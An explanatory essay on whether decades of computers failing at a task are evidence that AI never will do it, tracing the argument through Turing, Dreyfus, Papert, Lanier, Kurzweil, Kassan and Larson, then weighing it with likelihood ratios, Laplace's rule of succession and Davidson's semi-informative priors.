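# Past computer trends as evidence for what AI will never be able to do

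## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

The argument from the record is an inference from what computers have done, or failed to do, so far to what they will never do. It is one of the oldest forms of doubt about artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make machines perform tasks that people perform by thinking. X stands for the ability in question, which varies from speaker to speaker. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) listed examples of X, such as being kind, having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. He remarked that people usually offered no support for such claims, and he suspected that most of the claims rested on induction from the machines people had seen.

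Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineers have developed computers for fifty years.
2. In that time no computer has shown X.
3. What has held of computers so far will hold of all future computers.
4. So no computer will ever do X.

"Computer" here means a digital computer. Turing describes it as having a store, a unit that carries out single operations, and a control that makes the machine follow its instructions in the right order. The instructions are kept in the store, so the same machine can do a new task once someone writes a program for it. The second premise therefore covers every program anyone has run as well as every machine anyone has built. The conclusion also covers programs nobody has written.

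### Which fifty years

"Fifty years" could mean 1950 to 2000, starting with Turing's paper, or 1965 to 2015, the first half-century of Moore's law, the engineer Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady interval. Neither period reaches the present. As of December 2026, stored-program computers have existed for about 78 years, since the first one ran at Manchester in 1948, and AI has been a named field for 70, since a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956.

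So anyone who argues from "fifty years" today is either speaking loosely or leaving out a decade or more. The omission matters because the second premise has to be true when someone uses it, so a list of failures drawn up in 2000 needs checking again. The starting date also matters, because there were years when computers existed but nobody was trying to make one do X.

### Three forms of the argument

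In the absence form, which is the simplest, the speaker argues that no computer has ever fallen in love, so none ever will. In the direction form, the speaker grants that computers have improved, but not towards the ability in question. For example, the speaker might argue that computers have gained far more speed and memory without coming any closer to understanding what they process, so they will never understand it. The stall form starts from a line of research that made good progress at first and then stopped advancing. A critic in the late 1960s might have argued that translation programs had improved quickly and then stopped improving, and had therefore reached a limit.

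All three forms need the third premise, but in different versions. The absence form assumes that future machines will lack what past machines lacked. The direction form assumes that later improvement will continue in the same direction as earlier improvement, which treats a trend as a law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the philosopher of science warned against this because a trend can change or reverse when the conditions that produced it change. The stall form assumes that a line of work that has stopped will not start again.

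Anyone who uses the direction form, the claim that computers have come no nearer to X, also needs a way to measure the distance to X. Without one, "no nearer" means only "not there yet", which is the absence form.

### Valid arguments and strong ones

Logicians judge arguments by two standards, validity and strength. *Deductive and Inductive Arguments*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a valid argument as one whose form guarantees that the conclusion is true if the premises are. For example, Socrates is a man and all men are mortal, so Socrates is mortal. A strong argument makes its conclusion likely but doesn't guarantee it. For example, most Greeks eat olives and Socrates is a Greek, so Socrates eats olives. An argument can be valid or strong even if its premises are false. A valid argument with true premises is called sound, and a strong argument with true premises is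 called cogent.

The argument is invalid if it rests only on its first two premises, which describe the record. Suppose a laboratory builds a machine next year that does X. It would still be true that engineers worked for fifty years and that no computer showed X in that time, but the conclusion would be false. One consistent counterexample like this is enough to show that an argument is invalid.

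The third premise makes the conclusion follow, but all of the doubt is now about whether that premise is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example. The fact that it has rained every day so far this month does not strictly imply anything about today. If we add the premise that rain today is probable after such a run of wet days, it follows with certainty that it will probably rain today, but we have learned nothing more about the weather.

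Moreover, the third premise is false if read literally. Every computer of 1950 had less memory than a present-day telephone, but this was not true of all later computers. Such facts went out of date even within a few years. Turing recalled that a store of a thousand digits had been very rare until fairly recently, but by the time he wrote, the Manchester machine could store about 165,000 binary digits. The premise can therefore be true of at most some properties of computers. Whether the lack of X is one of them is a matter of probability, so the argument should be judged by how strong it is.

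Some people dispute whether arguments divide neatly into deductive and inductive kinds. Many textbooks classify an argument by what the arguer intends, which oddly allows the same argument to be both. This matters little for the argument from the record, because a speaker who says computers "can never" do X and one who only thinks it unlikely can cite the same fifty years of evidence.

### How to weigh a piece of evidence

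The usual measure of the weight of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of a home Covid-19 test taken by someone with symptoms. The test is positive for 94 per cent of people who have the disease, so it misses 6 per cent. It is negative for 98 per cent of people who do not have it. A negative result is therefore 98/6, or about 16, times as probable without the disease as with it.

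To use the ratio, one multiplies it by the odds that held before the test:

*odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence*

Someone who starts with an even chance of having Covid has odds of 1 to 1 against it. A negative test raises those odds to about 16 to 1, which leaves a chance of roughly 6 per cent. Someone who starts at 90 per cent ends at about 35 per cent after the same result. With a second brand that detects only 84 per cent of cases, a negative result multiplies the odds against by about 6 instead of 16, so the person who started at an even chance is left with 14 per cent.

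Fifty years in which no computer has done X are like a negative test result. Such a record is certain if no computer will ever do X, but it is also possible if some computer eventually will, because that day may not have come yet. The likelihood ratio in favour of "never" is therefore 1 divided by the probability of such a record if some computer will eventually do X. This ratio cannot be below 1, so the record never counts against "never", and it supports "never" whenever there was some chance that X would have arrived by now. But the support may be very weak. Like a negative result from a more sensitive test, the record is stronger evidence if people worked hard on X with adequate machines throughout the fifty years, and it is almost no evidence if hardly anyone tried.

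Nobody can put an exact figure on the sensitivity of half a century of computing, but the method can still be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with the case of continental drift. In the first half of the twentieth century, geologists knew that the coasts of Africa and South America fitted together and that rocks and fossils matched across the ocean. No one could calculate exact likelihoods, but this evidence was clearly far more probable if the continents had once been joined. Most geologists still dismissed the idea until the 1960s, chiefly because they saw no plausible way for a continent to move. Similarly, two people can agree about the record of computers but disagree about X if one has a separate reason to think X possible or impossible.

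### Five things that "cannot" may mean

People who say that computers cannot do X may mean any of five claims, and they can easily give evidence for a weak claim and then conclude a strong one.

| Claim | Example | What would establish it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X is logically impossible | One machine that correctly answers every yes-or-no question about what other machines will do | A mathematical proof |
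| X is physically impossible | A computer that runs for ever without a supply of energy | A well-tested law of nature |
| X is out of reach of present methods | Highly varied behaviour from a machine with a tiny store | An analysis of those methods |
| X is not coming soon | No program that passes a given test before a given year | Waiting until that year |
| X is not yet done | No program that has passed the test so far | A search of the record |

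The example in the first row comes from a result of Turing's. For any digital computer, even one with unlimited storage, there are questions of the type "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" that it will answer wrongly or not at all, however long it has. Another machine may answer those questions correctly but will fail on others. Mathematicians know this from a proof, so the claim does not depend on how computers have performed in the past.

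People easily mistake claims about present methods for claims about machines in general. Turing thought that people who complained that machines lacked varied behaviour were really complaining about their small storage capacity. The complaint was fair about the machines they had met, but it gave no grounds for judging later ones. A task beyond present methods may also become possible soon, since somebody may find a new method next year. Popper argued that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. If he was right, a survey of today's methods cannot show that every later method will fail or that one will succeed.

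Doubting that AI will do something by a given date is a much weaker claim than saying it never will. In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years a machine could be programmed to pass for human in typed conversation so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. To reject that forecast, someone needed only to believe that this would not happen by about 2000.

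Even saying that a computer has "not yet done" something can overstate its limits, because it may lack only the right program. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing, following the physicist Douglas Hartree, took this as a remark about the evidence she had. The Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could have imitated any digital machine that could originate something.

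"Never" is not among the five. Something that is impossible in either sense will never happen, but something possible may never happen either. Turing allowed that someone might make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream, but added that any attempt to do so would be idiotic. An ability that nobody wants may never be built. Even at its best, the argument from the record supports only the conclusion that AI "will never" do something, and further support is needed to conclude that it "could never" do it.

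### Why "never" and "some day" are hard to test

"No computer will ever do X" is a statement about every computer at every date. Popper stressed that experience cannot verify such universal statements, but a single counterexample can refute them. His example was the conservation of energy, which can be put as "there is no perpetual motion machine". Likewise, one computer that does X would refute the claim about computers, but fifty or even five hundred years without one would not rule it out for the following year.

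The opposite claim, "Some computer will some day do X", would be proved by one success, but no finite wait can refute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates the point with unicorns, where failing to see one in a particular place does not establish that nobody could see one somewhere else. Being impossible to refute is not a point in the claim's favor. If a date is added, as in "X by 2040" or "no X before 2040", either claim can be shown false.

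Even when a long wait cannot prove "never", it can make it more probable, by an amount that depends on the likelihood ratio. Popper would not have said this, because he rejected induction altogether and gave a theory credit only for surviving tests that it might well have failed. But on both views, a record without successes counts for almost nothing if it comes from years when nobody attempted X.

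Refuting a claim that computers will never do X also requires agreement that a computer has done X. Popper held that people must settle beforehand which observations would count as refuting a theory, and for many values of X they have not. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that he would not accept a machine as the equal of a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. A sonnet alone, however good, could not show that a machine had met that condition. Turing had a similar complaint. When he described a method a machine might use to do one of the things on his list, it made little impression because his listeners thought any mechanical method rather base. A claim that computers will never do X can be tested only after the person making it specifies what a computer would have to do to prove it wrong.

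## Who has argued from the record of computers, and how

### The critics Turing had in mind

In 1950 Turing collected claims from people he did not name. He described them as granting that machines could do everything he had mentioned but insisting that nobody would ever make one do X. Besides the examples above, the things on his list included telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, making someone fall in love with it, and being the subject of its own thought. These claims take the absence form, and the speakers did say "never".

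Turing suspected that these claims came from "scientific induction" based on the thousands of machines a person sees in a lifetime. They are ugly, each does one narrow job, and none is any use for a slightly different one, so the person concludes that all machines must be like that. He thought people reasoned this way mostly without noticing, much as a burnt child fears fire. The same habit had already misled people about computers. A few years earlier, when hardly anyone had heard of them, listeners tended not to believe what they were told about a computer's properties unless the speaker also explained how it was built.

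Only a handful of digital computers existed in 1950, so the record then was mostly of other machines. Someone who argues from the record today can point to far more computers, but Turing's replies do not depend on how many computers there are.

Turing's first reply was that the machines had small storage, which engineers could enlarge. This answers the complaint that machines lack varied behaviour, but it is a much weaker answer to the claim that they cannot fall in love, and Turing did not say that it covered everything. He also thought that human works and customs are poor material for induction, because reliable results require examining a very large part of space and time. His third reply was an example of induction from too narrow a sample. Most English children, he wrote, decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Their rule holds for the people around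 them but fails in France, and meeting more English people would not correct it.

Turing answered some items on the list separately, by describing how a machine might do them. A machine that draws general conclusions from examples will sometimes draw false ones, so it can make mistakes. He expected that machines would soon help to write their own programs, or predict the effects of changes to their own structure, and in that sense be their own subject matter. If a method like this works, it no longer matters how many earlier machines lacked the ability. But Turing suspected that many critics were really objecting that machines have no consciousness and were using the record only as an illustration, in which case a better record would not have changed their minds.

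### Dreyfus and the first decade of AI research

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known argument from stalled progress in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Early programs had shown simple forms of intelligent behaviour, and researchers believed that intelligent activities differ only in complexity, so they expected that a digital computer could eventually simulate all of them. Dreyfus saw the same sequence of early success, large claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment across the field. He suggested that an alchemist could be as pleased with his quicksilver and coloured solutions as researchers were with their early programs, without having made any gold. He later called the inference from early success to eventual success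 the "first-step fallacy".

A stall alone does not show whether the obstacle is permanent. Dreyfus thought this one was, because people process information in three ways that digital programs leave out: fringe consciousness (a background awareness of things one is not attending to), essence/accident discrimination (telling what matters in a situation from what does not) and ambiguity tolerance (coping with something that has more than one meaning). He divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that two of them could not be programmed because they depend on these human abilities. He classed draughts as programmable but not chess. He thought significant progress on the two unprogrammable types would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype was the human brain.

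His closing advice on what researchers could do now was "Nothing directly towards building machines which can be intelligent." In the long run, he wrote, they would have to think about non-digital automata.

Dreyfus's claims varied in strength. He claimed that the programs of his day could not cope with ambiguity or context, and that the optimism of 1965 would fade. He also claimed that no program could ever make a digital computer carry out two of the four types of activity, but he claimed no limit on machines in general. Dreyfus (1972) later accepted, in *What Computers Can't Do*, that someone could in principle build an artificial agent with a body, using components sufficiently like those of a human being.

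Ten years of disappointing results are fair evidence about the programs that produced them, but much weaker evidence about every program anyone could write for a digital computer. Dreyfus relied on philosophical arguments to extend his conclusion to all such programs. Only the first part of his 1972 book reviews research, from 1957 to 1967. The rest examines the assumptions behind the field's optimism and offers an alternative account of intelligence that gives a central role to the body and to human needs.

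Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist, wrote a sympathetic preface to Dreyfus's book, but he also identified the step that a critic would attack. He wrote that Dreyfus took slow progress as "a sign of impenetrable barriers" and not as a normal part of overcoming enormous difficulties, though the record is consistent with both.

### Papert's answer to the charge of stagnation

Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, replied to Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). His draft memo is openly hostile, with several remarks about Dreyfus's incompetence, but his arguments about stagnation can be judged separately from the insults.

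Dreyfus believed that computers were near their limit because he thought intelligence comes in separate kinds. Papert argued that this view of intelligence, and therefore Dreyfus's whole theory, depended on the claim that research had stalled.

He began by noting that most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from a 1963 anthology of the very earliest work. A survey based on such a source will show early success followed by nothing, whatever has happened since. An MIT chess program beat Dreyfus while one of his later articles was in press.

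Papert also questioned how progress in AI should be measured. The pioneers of aviation built whole aeroplanes, but by the 1960s a metallurgist who could not have built one might make a fundamental contribution to flight. Papert argued that AI researchers were likewise moving from complete demonstrations to specific technical problems, so an outsider who counted only the demonstrations would think the work had slowed down.

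Even a plain measurement could mislead. Dreyfus noted that a robot with an electronic eye and a mechanical hand took minutes to pick up a block, and he thought this was a bad sign for a robot that had to return a ball at table tennis. Papert replied that the delay came from the eye, a slow one the team had chosen because it was easy to write and change programs for it. The time fell by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's article was in press, and slightly different equipment could reduce it to a fraction of a second. The same robot had already caught a ball thrown to it.

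Papert's most durable point was that the attempts so far had been small. The early chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs. All the experiments Dreyfus discussed had taken less programming effort than a new programming language, and the computers were "puny". Even if the failures showed that the tasks were too much for those machines, Dreyfus never considered whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better.

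To sort out such cases, Papert listed four kinds of barrier:

- Turing barriers are things that no finite machine can do.
- Theory barriers are gaps in what people currently know.
- Economic barriers arise when a project needs, say, a hundred man-years of programming and nobody will pay for it.
- People barriers arise when too few talented people have the right knowledge and interests.

He thought that economic and human barriers explained most of the limitations of past experiments. If so, those limitations were about as likely whether or not AI could eventually overcome them, so they were little evidence for "never".

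Papert's explanation is hard to test, because anyone can blame a failure on too little money or too small a machine, and he did not say how large an effort would have to fail before the failure counted against him. He also flatly denied that there was any stagnation, but his evidence came mostly from chess, robotics and data handling. He said much less about language, where Dreyfus's criticisms of existing programs were strongest.

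### How Dreyfus's claims look in hindsight

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) included Dreyfus's 1965 paper among the five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They were impressed by how much Dreyfus got right. The optimism of 1965 faded, computers struggled with ambiguous language, and context and unconscious processes turned out to matter as much as he had said. They thought he was often "right for the right reasons", which makes luck a less likely explanation. They also thought people in 1965 had good grounds for doubting him, since he was an outsider who contradicted the experts and relied mostly on his own judgement.

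Armstrong and colleagues think Dreyfus went wrong by making his predictions too extreme. By 2014, digital computers could beat any human at chess, translate most passages at least understandably and win at *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show with ambiguously worded clues. Dreyfus had not foreseen that researchers would find new methods for the problems he had described. He later said that he had never called such achievements impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues did not accept this reading of his 1965 paper. The paper's wording supports them, because it says that progress must await an entirely different sort of computer, which is a stronger claim than that current programs are poor.

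The pattern Dreyfus noticed was a good guide to whether the promises of the 1960s would come true on time, but not to what digital computers could eventually do. Armstrong and colleagues argued that Dreyfus should have been less certain, and that the computer scientists should have accepted that he might be right and watched to see whether the cycle of excitement and stalling continued.

### Lanier, Kurzweil and the quality of software

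By 2000, hardware had been improving exponentially for decades, so it was hard to argue that computers as a whole had stalled. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, instead used the direction form of the argument in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He was attacking a belief he found common among his colleagues, that Moore's law would improve the quality of computing as well as the quantity. On the usual extrapolation, a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years. Lanier doubted anyone would know how to write the software for it.

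He claimed that software showed, if anything, a reverse Moore's law, becoming slower and more bloated as processors and memory improved. In 2000, a program on his laptop ran overnight to index his files so that he could search them. Ten years earlier, the same job had taken about an hour on a far slower laptop.

Lanier gave several reasons for this. With many algorithms, doubling the size of a problem more than doubles the time needed to solve it. Different parts of a computer also improve at different rates, so one part slows the rest. In his example, disks had grown faster than the connections that carried data to and from them. Large programs also accumulate old code that does not fit well with the new, and programmers in a hurry make this worse. Lanier called the general fault "brittleness", meaning that software breaks before it bends.

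If these are the causes, faster processors alone will not remove them, so Lanier's version is stronger than a bare claim that software has been bad and will stay bad. But he admitted he was not being entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved.

Lanier did not say "never". He saw no evidence that Moore's law could outrun the problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", which leaves room for them. He predicted that computers would not become superintelligent engineers in the next half-century if the previous half-century of software was a guide. He left open whether software is unwieldy because of human error or by its nature. He also expected a program to win the prize in an annual Turing test in the coming years, although he thought a machine could succeed because people had lowered their own standards.

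The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that software had in fact improved dramatically. His main example came from speech recognition:

| | 1985 | 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of a software package | $5,000 | $50 |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 100,000 words |
| Continuous speech | No | Yes |
| Time to train it to a user's voice | 3 hours | 5 minutes |

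Kurzweil added that accuracy had improved dramatically from a relatively poor level. Leaving accuracy aside, a dollar bought 10,000 times as many words of vocabulary in 2001 as in 1985.

The speech recognition example refutes the claim that software does not improve. It is much weaker evidence against Lanier, who had already made an exception for speech recognition and complained that software techniques had not kept up with hardware. A larger vocabulary also needs more memory and processing power, which had become much cheaper, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better programming and how much from better machines.

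Kurzweil's estimate for software in general is more useful. He thought programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the processing power available for a given price doubled about every year. At those rates, productivity grows about sixfold in sixteen years and processing power about 65,000-fold. He based this on his own experience that teams of three or four people were doing in a few months what, 25 years earlier, had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. If "a few months" means three or four, the work had fallen from 144 person-months to between 9 and 16, which gives a doubling time of about six to eight years. That is consistent with his estimate, but the evidence is an anecdote from one company.

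Both men took these figures to show that software lagged far behind hardware, but they disagreed about whether the lag would prevent machines from reaching human-level intelligence. Kurzweil thought that software was still improving exponentially, though more slowly, and that researchers could learn how to program intelligence by studying the brain. He expected detailed models of all its regions within thirty years. Lanier thought that the problems would get harder as fast as the means of solving them improved. Neither had a way to measure how far existing software was from the ability in dispute. They had measurements of indexing times and vocabulary sizes, but a program could improve on both without coming any closer to designing its own successor.

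Kurzweil also objected more generally to what he called "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people deep in the difficulties of a task to judge its future by their present rate of progress. In 1985, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, so the goal of finishing in 15 years seemed absurd to them. At a constant rate the job would have taken 10,000 years, but if the amount transcribed doubles each year, it takes about 14. Small early results are therefore weak evidence about the finishing date unless one also knows how fast the results are growing. But this objection applies only where something is growing, and Lanier argued that the relevant part of software might not be.

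Kurzweil answered the absence form differently. "AI is inherently the set of problems we have not yet solved," he wrote, because once a program reaches a goal, people stop calling it AI and treat it as a useful technique. If X means whatever computers have not yet done, the premise that no computer has shown X will always be true, however much computers achieve. His answer does not apply to a critic who names X in advance and keeps to it. Lanier had come close to doing this when he wrote that humans had shown no evidence of being able to write software that could begin designing its own successors.

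### Kassan and a half-century of disappointment

In 2006 the computer scientist Peter Kassan used the stall form of the argument in the magazine *Skeptic*. He described the history of robotics, and of AI in general, as grand visions and promising early results followed by "a half-century of stagnation and disappointment". He contrasted this with flight. Within 50 years of the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, militaries had used aircraft in two world wars, airlines were carrying passengers around the world and a jet had broken the sound barrier. More than 50 years of work on human-level AI, he wrote, had produced "nothing but promises and failures", and the goal was receding like a mirage.

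Kassan's comparison counts flight from its first success but AI from the proposal for its first conference. The matching period for flight would be the fifty years before 1903, which a writer in 1900 could have described much as Kassan described AI.

His examples are more convincing than the comparison. Scientists had studied the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has just over 300 neurons, for about 40 years without producing a working computer model of it. The CYC project, which Douglas Lenat led from 1984, aimed to type enough common knowledge into a computer for it to reason as people do. Lenat predicted that CYC would have human breadth and depth of knowledge by 2001, but in 2002 the project's website still quoted him as saying it stood "on the threshold of success". These cases are good evidence that the field's forecasts were unreliable, but they are evidence against human-level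 AI only to the extent that it needed those projects to succeed.

Kassan came close to saying "never" when he estimated how large a model of the brain would have to be. The human cortex has about a thousand trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each one needed a single line of code, the program would be 25 million times the size of Microsoft Windows, and he put the chance of completing it at "effectively zero". But he had just allowed that the program might be quite simple, with all the complexity in the data about each neuron and synapse. He dismissed the difference between program and data as unimportant, but his estimate depends on it, because nobody has to write data line by line.

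Kassan also judged artificial neural networks, programs loosely modelled on connected neurons, by the typical examples of his day, which had 64 inputs and usually no more than a hundred or so connections. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, most of them connection strengths. It is still far simpler than a cortex, but it is far larger than any network in the record Kassan relied on.

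A limit that Kassan quotes in his notes has a similar problem. Lanier wrote in 2002 that programmers would not produce anything larger than about 10 million lines unless they found a different way of creating software, yet Kassan gives the size of Windows as about 40 million lines. Perhaps Windows is better described as many programs than as one, but the example shows how quickly a limit based on past practice can need qualifying.

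In his notes, Kassan also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2000 that the annals of AI were "littered with broken promises" and that half a century after the first electronic computers nothing resembled an intelligent machine. This is Kassan's premise almost word for word, but Bostrom's article was called *When Machines Outsmart Humans*. Agreeing about the first fifty years did not commit either man to the other's view of what would follow.

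### Larson's more cautious version

Erik Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that human-level AI is not inevitable and that researchers are not already on the way to it, which is a weaker claim than the title may suggest. Larson, a computer scientist, gives the direction form of the argument, that success at narrow tasks such as games is no progress towards general intelligence. Modern systems work by induction, finding patterns in large amounts of data. People also rely on abduction, the step from a puzzling fact to a plausible explanation, and Larson holds that nobody knows how to program this in general.

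Larson says there is no known path from present methods to general intelligence and that finding one would take a discovery nobody can now foresee, which is a weaker claim than "never". Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith do put "never" in the title of their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, but they argue from the mathematics of complex systems, not from the record of computers.

Larson's caution makes his position easier to defend, since a new method would not show that he was wrong to call it unforeseen. It also limits what he can conclude about the future, since nobody can say that an unforeseeable discovery is far away.

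## How much fifty years without success should change a probability

Fifty years without success is some evidence that AI will never be able to do a task, just as a negative medical test is some evidence that a patient doesn't have a disease. The common objection that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong. We can use probability theory to work out how strong the evidence is.

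### Why failure counts as evidence

Suppose that in 1956 someone thinks X is probably possible but is not sure. If a computer does X within fifty years, that person will become certain that X is possible. Since success would raise the probability, failure must lower it. This is because the starting probability has to equal the average of the two later ones, each weighted by the chance of ending up with it:

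*P(possible) = P(success) × P(possible, given success) + P(failure) × P(possible, given failure)*

The starting probability is an average of the two later ones, so if one of them is above the starting probability, the other must be below it. Writers on probability call this rule the conservation of expected evidence.

For example, suppose a person starts out 90 per cent confident that X will eventually arrive and sees a 20 per cent chance that it will arrive within fifty years. Then 0.90 = 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.875, so fifty years of failure should lower the person's confidence to 87.5 per cent. Someone who also starts at 90 per cent but sees a 60 per cent chance of success in that time should come down to 75 per cent. Someone who saw no chance of success within fifty years should not change their estimate.

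In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson uses the example of a red button to show how a failure should change a probability. God has flipped a coin. If it landed heads, each press of the button has an 80 per cent chance of making a popping sound, and if it landed tails, the chance is only 1 per cent. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5 per cent. If that press is silent, the probability of heads falls from 50 to about 17 per cent, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to about 14 per cent.

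One silent press changes the odds a lot because a pop was likely if the coin had landed heads. With computers, nobody knows how likely success was in any given year, so a forecaster has to allow for that uncertainty too.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning works for a run of failures.

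We can treat each year of work on X as a trial, a unit of effort that might have produced the ability. We assume that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and that before the first trial every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

If *p* were known, the chance of N failures in a row would be (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself N times. Averaging this over all the values of *p* gives

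*chance of N failures in a row = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᴺ dp = 1/(N + 1)*

The chance of N + 1 failures in a row is therefore 1/(N + 2). To find the chance that the next trial fails after N failures, divide the second figure by the first, which gives (N + 1)/(N + 2). So:

- The next trial succeeds with probability 1/(N + 2).
- The next M trials all fail with probability (N + 1)/(N + M + 1).

After 50 years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/52, or about 1.9 per cent. The chance of success within ten years is about 16 per cent. The median further wait is 51 years, because the chance of no success in that time is 51/(51 + 51), or one half. There is a 10 per cent chance of waiting more than 459 years and a 1 per cent chance of waiting more than 5,049. The chance of no success shrinks towards zero as the number of further years grows.

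If fifty years of failure were all anyone knew about X, they should expect to wait roughly another fifty years for success, with a good chance of a much longer wait, assuming people keep trying.

### Why the rule gives "never" no chance

Someone who argues from the past record could fairly object that Laplace's assumptions rule out "never" from the start. If no number of trials would ever produce X, then *p* is exactly 0. But Laplace's assumptions spread probability evenly over all values of *p* between 0 and 1, so any single value, including 0, has a probability of zero. Evidence cannot raise that probability, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

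Rudolf Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) sets out a system for measuring how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In this system, a universal law about infinitely many things has probability zero, however many instances have agreed with it. "No computer will ever do X" is such a law if there is no limit to the number of future trials. Even with a limit, its probability can be tiny. If there will be a million trials in all and the first fifty have failed, the chance that the rest also fail is 51 in 1,000,001 under Laplace's rule, or about 1 in 20,000.

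Carnap did not think this made laws useless. An engineer who relies on a law of physics needs it to hold only for the next bridge, and the probability of that can be very high. Laplace's rule likewise gives a 98 per cent chance of failure in the next year after fifty years of failure. But this doesn't support the conclusion "never", which is about all future trials.

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist who also worked on the theory of probability, thought it was a mistake to give general laws a starting probability of zero. Scientists come to believe such laws after a limited number of observations, and they could not reasonably do so if every law started at zero. He proposed giving a law a positive probability at the start, so that evidence could raise it.

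Jeffreys's remedy gives the argument from the record a fairer test than Laplace's rule does. He assigns part of the starting probability to the claim that X is impossible, and the rest to the claim that X is possible but of unknown difficulty. Probability theory does not settle how large the starting probability that X is impossible should be.

### What happens when "impossible" starts at 10 per cent

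Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent probability that X is impossible, meaning that no number of trials would produce it. If X is impossible, fifty failures are certain. If X is possible and every value of *p* is equally likely, the chance of fifty failures is only 1/51. The probability that X is impossible after fifty failures is then

*0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 1/51) = 0.85*

Fifty years of failure would raise the probability that the task is impossible from 10 to 85 per cent, which looks like strong support for the argument from past failure.

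However, it depends on a strange assumption. If every value of *p* is equally likely, the average value is one half, so the person must have thought, before work began, that X had an even chance of arriving in the first year if it was possible at all. Someone who believed that should be very surprised by fifty years of failure.

Now suppose the first-trial probability, the chance of success assigned to the first trial before any failure, is 1/300. This is Davidson's preferred figure for human-level AI. Using his generalisation of Laplace's rule, which the next part of this section explains, the chance of fifty failures if X is possible is 299/349, or about 86 per cent. The calculation becomes

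*0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 299/349) = 0.115*

The same fifty years now raise "impossible" from 10 to only about 11.5 per cent. Other first-trial probabilities give these results:

| First-trial probability | Chance of success within 50 years if X is possible | Probability that X is impossible after 50 failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 98% | 85% |
| 1/10 | 85% | 42% |
| 1/100 | 34% | 14% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 11.5% |
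| 1/1000 | 5% | 10.4% |

Fifty years without success should lower the probability that AI will ever do a task more if success seemed likely within that time. Someone who expected the task to be easy should lower their estimate a lot, while someone who always thought it would take centuries should barely change theirs.

Moving from 10 per cent to 99 per cent confidence that X is impossible requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 891. A record without success is that strong only if X, supposing it possible, had about a 99.9 per cent chance of arriving by now. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it would take about 2,400 years of failure to raise the probability of impossibility from 10 to 50 per cent, and about 266,000 years to raise it to 99 per cent.

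Someone who argues from the record can therefore reach "almost certainly impossible" in two ways. They can start out nearly convinced, in which case the record adds little to their confidence. Or they can claim that X would almost certainly have arrived by now if it were possible, which needs separate evidence about how hard X is and how seriously people have tried.

### How Davidson corrects Laplace's rule

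Davidson wrote his report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, to work out when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what someone should have believed in 2021 if they had been isolated since 1956 and had learned each year only how much effort was going into AI research and whether AGI existed yet.

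This is close to the evidence used in the absence form of the argument, but Davidson was forecasting when AGI might arrive, not trying to show that it is impossible.

He began with Laplace's rule. AI research had failed to produce AGI in each of the 64 years from 1957 to 2020, so the rule gave a probability of 1 − 65/81, or about 20 per cent, for AGI by the end of 2036. He thought this was too high and gave several objections to the rule.

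The rule implies that the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 had a 50 per cent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly, as people knew in 1956. A forecast that starts out far too optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 years of failure, because only those failures have lowered it.

The answer also depends on the length chosen for a trial, which is arbitrary. The chance of success in the first ten years is 91 per cent with one-year trials, 83 per cent with two-year trials and 99 per cent with one-month trials.

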